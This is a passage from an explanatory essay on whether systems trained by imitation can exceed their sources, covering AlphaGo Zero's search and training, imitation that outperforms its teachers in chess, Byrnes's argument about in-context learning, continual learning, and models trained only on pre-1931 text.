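Here Q(d) is the value the learner gives to the symbol the other player chose, and α is the strength of imitation. If Q(d) starts at 0.4 and α is 0.2, seeing the choice once raises Q(d) to 0.52, and seeing it again raises Q(d) to about 0.62.

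In experiments with 24 and 44 people, the third explanation fitted best when the other player was skilled. It also fitted best in a third experiment, where 302 people saw choices recorded from real participants. When the computer played badly, a model that ignored the other player fitted best. People also gave more weight to their own rewards than to anyone else's choices.

The finding that copying works through the learner's own values seems to support Byrnes, but the formula also looks a lot like pretraining, which raises the score of the observed token in proportion to 1 − p. Najar et al. acknowledge that a one-step task can't distinguish between an extra reward, a higher value and a direct, lasting change in the tendency to choose the symbol. The last of these would be much closer to what happens in an LLM. Participants also had to select the other player's choice themselves before they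 could continue, which may have strengthened the effect. Since they saw only abstract choices, the experiment doesn't test how people copy movements.

People can also copy as in the ice cream example, by working out what somebody else wants. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), participants watched others choose between slot machines that paid out foods the participants couldn't see. Some of the players shared the participants' tastes and others didn't. Participants inferred which machine gave which food instead of copying the choices. Najar and colleagues suggest that people do this when they can learn only by watching others, and use the simpler method when they are also getting rewards themselves.

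Better evidence for Byrnes comes from how selective people are. In the third experiment by Najar's team, participants copied the better player more than the worse one only if they had been told the players' scores on an intelligence test. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, showed that reward can teach people whether to copy at all. In their model, a hunter's estimate of the value of hunting rabbits might be

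Q = (size of the rabbit × w₁) + (share of others hunting rabbits × w₂)

Each reward or disappointment adjusts both weights. If following the crowd keeps leading to rewards, w₂ rises, and the hunter becomes more likely to follow crowds in general. If it keeps failing, w₂ can become negative, and she will do the opposite of what the crowd does.

In the first of six experiments, with 285 people, the majority's choice was usually the better one in half of the conditions and the worse one in the rest. Participants then chose between two new options with equal chances of reward. On the first trial, 92% of those for whom the majority had been a good guide followed it, compared with 30% of those for whom it had been a bad guide.

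A base model also copies selectively, writing like a physicist in one context and like a spammer in another. But it selects according to whose text it seems to be continuing, whereas these participants chose whom to copy based on what had brought them rewards. This difference supports Byrnes, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that the motive to copy always comes from reward, because people might also have an innate tendency to copy that reward only adjusts. The zoo visitors copied the useless steps even though they got nothing for doing so. Byrnes can say that they unconsciously wanted to do the task properly, but if any copying counts as wanting to copy, no experiment could prove him wrong.

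### Drawing a circle with a teapot

If LLMs only imitate and children do more, children should be better at finding new uses for things. The psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested this in 2023. They asked how to draw a circle without the usual tool and offered a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with drawing, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced.

When given creative puzzles, 85% of children and 95% of adults chose correctly, according to Psyche's *New experiments show that very young children are better at solving creative puzzles than ChatGPT and other AI models*. The five models' scores ranged from about 8%, for Text-davinci-003, to 76%. Yiu concluded in the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* that such models can summarise conventional wisdom but can't improve on it as a child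 can.

These scores are out of date, and even in 2023 the gap between the worst and best models was far larger than the gap between the best model and the children, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what imitation can teach. The models also worked from written descriptions, as Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* explains, while children have handled round objects all their lives. If a current model picks the teapot, that proves little, because its training text probably includes articles about this study. A useful test would need new problems, preferably ones where the model has to try the tool and see what happens.

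### Learning a skill and inventing it

A girl who learns long division watches her teacher, tries some sums and finds out which are right. She may work at it because she enjoys it, or because she wants to finish and go out to play. None of this requires her brain to turn what she sees directly into behaviour, as pretraining does in an LLM. But she didn't invent long division, and almost certainly never would have. So Byrnes can be right that brains learn differently from LLMs even if, as the anthropologists argue, other people invented most of what an adult knows how to do.

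*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage during the last 3.3 million years* argues that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and that trial and error works best within structures such as apprenticeship. An apprentice still has to practise, but her teacher has already ruled out most of the methods that would fail.

Byrnes traces an LLM's skill to the people who wrote its training text. A seal hunter's skill can be traced in the same way to generations of earlier hunters. Byrnes also argues from history that humans invented farming, science and rockets without outside help, but whole societies did that over thousands of years. This is no evidence that one person could do the same. Even the Polar Inuit, whose brains were as good as anyone's, couldn't work out how to make kayaks again. So an LLM that fails to found a new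 science fails at something nearly every human also fails at.

The historical argument still shows a difference between humans and base models, because human societies built up a culture when they had none to copy, whereas a base model would have nothing to learn from without human text.

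## Can a system trained by imitation outperform the people it copied?

Go players have developed a culture of openings, proverbs and textbooks over thousands of years. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. Go is therefore one of the few difficult tasks on which researchers have compared imitation, reinforcement learning and planning directly.

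### Starting from human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which allows roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences of play. A program can't examine them all, so it needs a way to pick out the moves worth considering and to estimate how good a position is without playing the game to the end.

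In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how AlphaGo learned from human games and then from self-play. First, they trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move the human played. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and RL made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, they trained a value network on another 30 million positions, taken from self-play, to predict the winner.

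During a game, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a search through possible future moves. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo's search worked better when the imitation network suggested moves than when the RL network did, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL optimizes for the single best one. RLVR later reduced the variety of language models' outputs too.

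### Starting from the rules

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It had the rules built in and began by playing at random. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its single network, which takes the board position as input, assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. Before every move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a path of possible moves to a position the network hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move on the path.

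At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest Q + U, where

U ∝ P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. Suppose the network gives move A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The bonus U favours A at first. After five simulations have tried A, its bonus is proportional to 0.6 / 6 = 0.1, compared with 0.3 for B, so the program will try B unless A has produced clearly better results. If B then leads to better positions, it attracts more and more of the simulations. At the end, the counts might look like this:

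| Move | Network's first guess | Simulations | Share after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 400 | 25% |
| B | 30% | 1,120 | 70% |
| C | 10% | 80 | 5% |

The program uses these counts to choose its move. After the game, it trains the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of the result, p(a) is its first guess for move a, and π(a) is that move's share after the search. (The full formula also penalises large weights.) Training therefore moves the first guess towards the last column of the table. In similar positions, the next search starts from a better guess and can spend more of its simulations on good moves.

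After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, so a system that begins by imitating people can go far beyond them if it also gets RL and search. We can't tell from AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master how much the human games held Master back, because Master also used hand-designed input features.

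The search matters during play as well as in training. The larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. If the rating scale held over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

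### One network design, two teachers

To find out what human games were worth, the team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in them, and compared it with the network that had learned from self-play for three days:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted professionals' moves | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professionals' games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
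| Playing strength | Better at first | Better within 24 hours |

The self-play network played Go better but was worse at predicting professionals' moves. Even after 40 days, the larger network predicted only 51.3% of them. When a professional makes a mistake, a network that prefers the better move gets the prediction wrong.

The human-trained network was at a disadvantage because it learned from amateurs' games. A network trained on professionals' games might have stayed ahead of AlphaGo Zero for longer than 24 hours. But AlphaGo Zero later beat programs that had beaten the best professionals, so better human games would probably only have delayed the result.

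AlphaGo Zero chose the same moves as professionals about half the time, even though it had never seen a human game. It rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then eventually chose previously unknown variations over them. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

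*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could identify many human chess concepts in its network's internal activity. So people and RL systems can learn the same idea independently.

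### Imitating a stronger version of itself

The second term in AlphaGo Zero's training formula is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, with the search's choices in place of a human's. The team used the same formula to train a network on human games, but gave the human's move a probability of 100% and put less weight on the game's result. Both networks therefore learned their moves by imitation, one from people and the other from its own search.

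Without the search, AlphaGo Zero would have learned nothing by copying its own moves. If a network trains on moves drawn from its own probabilities, the updates cancel out on average, just as they did for "Canberra" once its probability matched the data. AlphaGo Zero's policy improved because the search usually found better moves than the network's first guess. It could do this because it could compute exactly which position each move led to, and because the results of finished games corrected the network's estimates of who was winning.

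This makes it hard to tell from a system's update rule whether it is an imitator or a reinforcement learner. Byrnes classifies systems by where their skill came from, and by that standard AlphaGo Zero is clearly a product of RL and planning. The same question arises when developers train a language model to imitate its own successful solutions. The training rule is imitation, but someone or something had to determine which solutions were successful, and that information was not in the human text.

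### A better player made from weaker ones

Imitation alone can produce a model that outperforms everyone it learned from, even without search to supply a stronger teacher. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Transcendence* as a kind of majority vote.

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 75% with 11 such experts and about 98% with 101.

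A model that learns from all three experts' answers gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. If we sample from these probabilities, the model is right 60% of the time, no better than the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that when every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, a perfect imitator scores the average of its experts, which can't be higher than the best of them. But if we lower the temperature far enough, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, which is the majority's.

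Like power sampling, voting makes things worse when the most common answer is wrong. It also doesn't help if the experts all make the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with chess. They trained small transformers on games from the website Lichess by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

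The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature close to zero, but did not exceed their sources with ordinary sampling. Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the explanation, because weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move. If they make these mistakes in different places, the most common move in each position is usually sound.

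The effect vanished for the third model, which did not get beyond 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players play more alike. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 chose from a narrower range of moves than players in the weaker groups, so there was less disagreement for a vote to correct. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three data sets, and most middlegame positions were too rare to include. None of the three models got much beyond 1500, so the limit may instead be how well such a small network can play without being given the board position.

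Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, showed that a model can outperform the experts it imitates even when each expert is wrong most of the time. They invented facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer while the other 80 are spread across many wrong ones, so the right answer is still the most common.

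Real people tend to have the same misconceptions, as the writers who chose Sydney did. Abreu and colleagues describe a second way for a model to outperform its sources, which works even when they share misconceptions. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mixture of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If 80% of the writing in each field comes from its specialist, a model that copies the writing scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% in both fields, without any change in temperature. LLMs surely gain a lot from this, because people write more about what they know.

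In the third way that Abreu and colleagues describe, a model combines what different experts know. One expert may know who founded a company and another where the founder was born. A model that learns both facts, and learns how such facts fit together, could answer a question that neither expert could answer alone.

A vote can only choose among answers that people already give. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol astonished Lee and the commentators. A pure imitator would give such a move a low probability because people hardly ever play it, and lowering the temperature would make it rarer still. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

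### Lessons for grandmasters

A surprising move could come from calculation alone, without a new idea. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new ideas that people could learn. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and searched the network's activity for patterns that distinguished the two. They called each pattern a concept.

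Most of these patterns were not useful. To filter them, the team took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving a concept, and trained it on examples. They kept a concept only if the weaker version learned to find the right moves in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only those that the network's activity on AlphaZero's games could account for better than its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

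Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

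In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes each side one move, but it draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king's position. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would lose.

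Chess players already knew how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen. The novelty was combining the two in this kind of position, for an advantage that takes many moves to appear. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

The scores alone are weak evidence that the grandmasters learned specific concepts. Only four took part, and a puzzle counted as solved only if they chose AlphaZero's move. They may also have started looking for strange moves in general after seeing a few strange solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule it out. The teaching also had limits. In one example from the team's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a grandmaster found AlphaZero's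 move before the lesson but missed its choice in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

There is better evidence that AlphaZero had ideas missing from human play, since it plays far better than people, never learned from their games, and finds plans that world champions miss. RL and planning produced these ideas together, with search finding the lines of play and training storing what they had in common in the network.

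### What Go has that most problems lack

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but its programmers gave it the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the result of any move without trying it in the real world. If games averaged 150 moves, its three-day training run involved about a trillion simulations. A biologist can't run a trillion experiments, and a slightly inaccurate simulator of cells would lead the search to plans that work only in the simulator.

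A game of Go also ends with a definite winner, though the team had to choose its scoring rules carefully because the usual ones don't give a clear result if a game stops before the borders are settled. A new company or a political theory, by contrast, may take decades to judge, and people may still disagree. Self-play also provides an equally strong opponent at every stage. By comparison, a theorem-proving program has exact rules and a reliable checker, but it still needs a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

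Byrnes uses AlphaZero as a standard for what it would mean for RL to be the main source of a system's power. Starting with little more than the rules, it built up knowledge that surpassed what chess and Go players had accumulated over centuries. He thinks RLVR hasn't done anything similar for LLMs so far.

One reader objected that AlphaZero is a poor guide to how quickly AI will improve in other fields, because most lack the properties that made Go suitable for it. Byrnes replied that he was making a narrower point about where LLMs' abilities come from. He said that if nobody should have expected RLVR to build a huge body of new knowledge, that strengthens his claim.

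He is right about origins, but AlphaZero is a very high standard. An LLM could fall far short of it, as any single person would, and still contribute ideas that people lack. RLVR also starts from a model that already has most human concepts, so there is less need to build new ones from nothing. It is fairer to judge a model as we judge people, by how much it adds to what it inherited. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are direct evidence about how much models can add.

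Byrnes has loosely compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. A critic pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and that they got much of the way using human heuristics and imitation. By that analogy, LLMs could automate a lot of human work before brain-like AI arrives, whereas Byrnes expects a much more sudden change.

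Byrnes also suspects that imitation would hinder brain-like AI. He argues that if hearing Bob say something automatically made Alice say it too, she would understand less, because she wouldn't get to wonder whether Bob was right. The evidence from Go is mixed. AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, but the original AlphaGo searched better with a network that imitated people, and Master was first trained to imitate people and still beat every professional it played. In Go, at least, a program that starts by imitating people can learn to play better than they do if it can reliably detect their mistakes.

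## Can a language model master ideas that were missing from its training data?

AlphaGo Zero kept improving because training changed its weights after each batch of games. A language model in use can learn only from its input, which includes the documents a user supplies and the text the model has already written. In March 2026 Byrnes argued that learning from input can't take a model far beyond the ideas in its training data. His argument was about imitative learning, but he later said it also applies to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

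### Imitating a learner

Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to imitate a deep Q network, an early DeepMind program that taught itself Atari games by RL. The transformer trains on every move the program makes in Breakout over a million rounds of learning, from random play to skilled play. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may well reproduce the skill in its training data. But Byrnes doesn't think it would go on finding new strategies over ten million more moves, as the real program would if it kept training.

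To keep imitating a deep Q network as it learns, a transformer with fixed weights would have to work out what millions of updates would do to the other network's weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs, discover that a deep Q network had produced the record, and run one, but a transformer can only find the closest match among the functions it can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to learn the result of millions of updates is to carry them out.

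Byrnes says the same about imitating people. An LLM can imitate how Joe would write after he had studied category theory for a month, but Byrnes doesn't think it could imitate Joe after he had spent years working on a field nobody has written about.

He does accept that a model can imitate a little learning. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a transformer can get the effect of a weight update without changing any weights. Suppose the input gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks what 3 leads to. An ordinary learner might predict y = wx, starting with w = 0. One step of gradient descent, the standard method of updating weights, gives

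w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.2, then w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. A transformer has a mechanism called attention, which lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. A simple form of attention can multiply the new input by each earlier input and use the results to weight the earlier answers:

0.2 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 6

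The answer is the same, although w was never stored as a weight. In this construction, each further step of learning takes another layer, so a network with 100 layers could imitate only about 100 steps.

Byrnes therefore thinks future LLMs might match a sealed room of human geniuses for one minute, but not for a hundred years. After a century, the people would have founded new sciences and schools of philosophy. He is answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has talked of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and suggested that longer inputs might be enough for models to learn on the job.

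Some researchers say they have already trained imitators to learn. In algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, a transformer trains on the whole learning history of RL agents and then seems to improve by itself in new tasks. Byrnes suspects that these transformers mostly learn good moves rather than how to discover them. Similarly, someone who watches a friend spend an hour beating a difficult video game opponent may beat the same opponent in five minutes, because she has seen its weak point. He suggests cutting off the learning history while the RL agent is still mediocre, to see whether the transformer goes on to surpass it. He found no such result in the three papers he read.

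A reader of his essay tried something similar on a very small scale, training a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds. The network kept learning sensibly until round 100. But that strategy only requires remembering how often each machine was tried and how much it paid, so the network had no growing body of knowledge to keep track of.

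### A model without linear algebra

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, developers train an LLM from scratch on text from which they have removed linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers). They also remove everything that depends on it, including most of machine learning. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer them or develop the subject further.

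His reason is that the ideas depend on one another. A textbook might explain that an eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector whose direction the matrix doesn't change, except perhaps to reverse it. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 1 × 1 + 2 × 1) = (3, 3), which is three times the original. A reader can't follow even a clear explanation like this without knowing how a matrix multiplies a vector, which requires knowing what vectors and matrices are.

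A transformer has a limited number of steps to work through a chain of dependent ideas. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed at the same position and at earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above. The network can therefore process a thousand pages in parallel, yet it can't follow a chain that needs more steps than it has layers. A hypothetical network with 100 layers that needed eight of them to get from one new idea to the next could follow a chain of twelve before it had to produce a token. If the ideas were already in its weights, the early layers could recognise "eigenvector" at once and leave the later ones free to use the concept.

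A student who opens the same textbook also finds it unintelligible at first. But her brain changes as she studies, and after some weeks she can read it easily. Byrnes points out that sending her notes back in time to her earlier self wouldn't help much, because she would still need weeks to learn the subject. He thinks the original notes of Arthur Cayley, one of the inventors of matrices, would help the model no more than the textbooks would.

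As everyday evidence, Byrnes says LLMs do best at self-contained tasks of familiar kinds and tend to fail on private codebases with many unusual, interdependent parts. This fits his theory but supports it only weakly, because new employees also take a long time to learn such codebases.

### Can a model teach itself on paper?

However, a model can perform more steps by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million steps in a row. It could work out what a matrix does, write an explanation, and then use that explanation when learning about eigenvectors.

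Byrnes answers that the model's own writing is equivalent to more textbook text. Each time the network produces a token, it reads the whole text "with fresh eyes" and has to make sense of it in one pass. If the experts' good explanations already in the textbooks don't help the model understand eigenvectors in a single pass, he sees no reason why its own explanations would.

The reader who raised this point replied that the model's own explanations might suit it better than any expert's. RL could reward a model for finding analogies it can absorb quickly, noticing when it hasn't understood something, and looking elsewhere in the text when an explanation fails. The process might be messy and inefficient, but the human invention of linear algebra was messy and inefficient too.

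Byrnes's argument is strongest if each token requires an understanding of the whole subject, but many tasks can be done in steps that each require only a small part of it. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but on paper they only have to deal with a few digits at a time. Similarly, a model that has written "this matrix triples this vector" can use that fact in its next step without going back over what an eigenvector is. So a model could plausibly do exercises, perhaps quite hard ones, with concepts it has only read about. Research is a harder case, since choosing which conjecture to pursue may require keeping many of the concepts in mind at once. Written reasoning also loses information, because a token carries at most about 17 bits, while the network's activity at a single position consists of thousands of numbers.

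The same reader argued that the model doesn't have to rely on words alone. As a transformer writes, it stores part of its activity at each position in the key-value cache, and later positions use this through attention. In the example with 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, stored activity served the same purpose as an updated weight. By the end of a good explanation of matrices, the stored activity might contain a compact representation of the whole idea that the model can use later.

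Byrnes objected that this activity can't move down through the network. Layer 4 at the seventy-second token can't use what layer 7 worked out at the twelfth. If the model needed most of its layers to build a concept, only the last few layers can use the result. The reader agreed that this is how transformers work, but thought that a model could get around this limit by writing the concept down in words that its early layers can quickly interpret. The argument about stored activity therefore returns to the question of how much understanding a model can put into words.

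Somebody else asked what would happen if the first layer received the last layer's output from the previous token. The fixed weights still wouldn't contain the new concepts, but they might only need to contain a method of learning, while the network's activity held the concepts. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough memory could do this in principle. But he doesn't believe that training would ever find the right weights, and he expects such a network to need many times more compute to run than an ordinary learning algorithm.

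### Better notes and new weights

Much of what people want from continual learning may not require new concepts. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay defending the use of notes, describes a model that ends each task by writing a few short memories, which stay in its input, and longer documentation, which it can look up when necessary. If the model can read a million tokens at once, keeps half of that space free for its current task and adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day, the memories will fill the other half in 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and condense them.

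Models haven't been very good at writing notes for future copies of themselves, because they have to predict what information a copy will already have and what it will still need. The essay suggests training this skill with RL. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, which new copies would then use on other tasks. About nine-tenths of these tasks would be similar to the original and most of the rest unrelated, so that models also learn when to ignore a note. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for long notes. The proposal is untested, and the essay concedes that the model's general intelligence would improve only when its developer trained the next version. The method is a good way to help a model remember what a customer said last week, but a weaker way to teach it linear algebra.

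Developers can also put new knowledge into the weights. Simply training a model on each day's experience works badly, because a day provides very little data and the new training can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common way to make smaller changes is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer uses a grid W of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

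W′ = W + BA

If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. Developers normally find these numbers through many steps of training. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI presented Doc-to-LoRA, which instead trains a second network to read a document and produce the adapter (B and A) almost instantly.

Byrnes said that this was a cool idea but not what he meant by real continual learning. A reader replied that current adapters may just be too small, and that one with as many parameters as the original model could perhaps hold the knowledge of a new field. The second network has fixed weights and a limited number of layers, so Byrnes's argument about the textbook seems to apply to it as well. But it could install the book one chapter at a time, with the updated model helping to interpret the next chapter. Nobody in the exchange cited evidence that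 this works for a whole subject.

Byrnes accepts that a program which collected a model's discoveries and repeatedly trained the model on them would count as continual learning, but he argues that the learning would come from that program, not from the model's imitation of people who learn. He also predicts that a closed group of LLMs couldn't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader mentioned a new mathematical system that seemed to work somewhat like this, Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people made progress in mathematics long before such programs existed. He ended the exchange by saying that time would tell.

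Nobody in this debate seems to think that a single pass through a transformer can reproduce years of study. The participants disagree about whether written reasoning, notes and occasional retraining are an adequate replacement, and about how often anyone needs one. The reader who defended written reasoning argued that AI research, for instance, already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and machine learning. A model that learned these in pretraining could make a lot of progress in the field without mastering anything as new to it as linear algebra is to the model in the thought experiment.

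### Models that have never heard of computers

Byrnes said that nobody had carried out his experiment. Asking an existing model to pretend it doesn't know linear algebra won't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge affects the answer only indirectly. But several groups have trained models entirely on old text, so they can test the models on ideas that came later.

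One of the largest is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). In the test closest to Byrnes's, the researchers asked a series of such models to write short programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. The models had never seen a programming language, so the researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the input as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem.

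The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but they say the models have a long way to go before their programming is impressive.

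This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but it is not a strong test of his claim. The models were weak, and they got examples without a textbook to explain them. Levine and colleagues next planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Part of the weakness comes from poor transcription of old books. In their experiments, training on conventional machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie also did worse than its modern twin on standard tests, and removing questions that nobody could have understood in 1930 closed only about half the gap.

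Smaller models are even less suitable. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a network with 3.29 billion weights, which its developer trained further on old physics texts to prepare it for RL aimed at discovery. It can read only 2,048 tokens at once, or about three pages, which is too few to fit a textbook.

Keeping later knowledge out is also hard, because old books may have modern introductions and files may have the wrong date. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War got into Talkie. Its developers also used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it during chat training, which brought in some modern habits. Leaks like these would cast doubt on a model's success, though they can't explain why a model fails.

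To look for leaks, researchers measure a model's surprise (how improbable it rates the text) on descriptions of events from different years. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that, across 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, the surprise of several historical models began to rise around the date when their training text ended. This rise is evidence against leaks, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, shows that it isn't proof. When the researchers tested other models of older text, surprise also rose after 1840, even in one whose training collection included the history they used for the test.

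A cutoff date is also a crude way to remove a subject from training data. Matrices were well known by 1930, so talkie could not be used to test Byrnes's own example. Even a cutoff of 1840 would leave traces, because Chinese mathematicians were solving systems of linear equations by manipulating columns of numbers about two thousand years ago. And a model trained only on old books lacks much more than one branch of mathematics. To run the experiment properly, a developer would have to train a large modern model twice, with and without the subject, and give both versions the same further training.

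The cutoff also allows a test of invention. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Byrnes's experiment is easier in one respect, because the model is given the theory and only has to master it.

### Unfamiliar games in a brain scanner

Games with unknown rules test a simpler ability, which is learning how a small world works while the model's weights stay fixed. They also let researchers compare models directly with people. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 adults who learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The games took place on a grid of coloured squares, and nobody told the players what the colours meant or how to win. Later levels added new rules.

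The researchers gave the same games to eight open reasoning models as text listing each object's colour and position. The models kept a record of everything they had seen, done and reasoned, but their weights didn't change. For comparison, the researchers tested two deep RL agents, which had to learn each game through training. Double DQN is model-free, while EfficientZero learns a world model to plan with. A third agent, EMPA, used statistical inference to work out the rules from a list of possible rules that people had written for it.

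The main measure was how many steps a player took to win a level for the first time. The team compared each agent's spread of times with the human one on a logarithmic scale, where a distance of 0 would mean they were identical:

| Player | Distance from people's times to first win | Median steps to win the same level again |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
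| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 |

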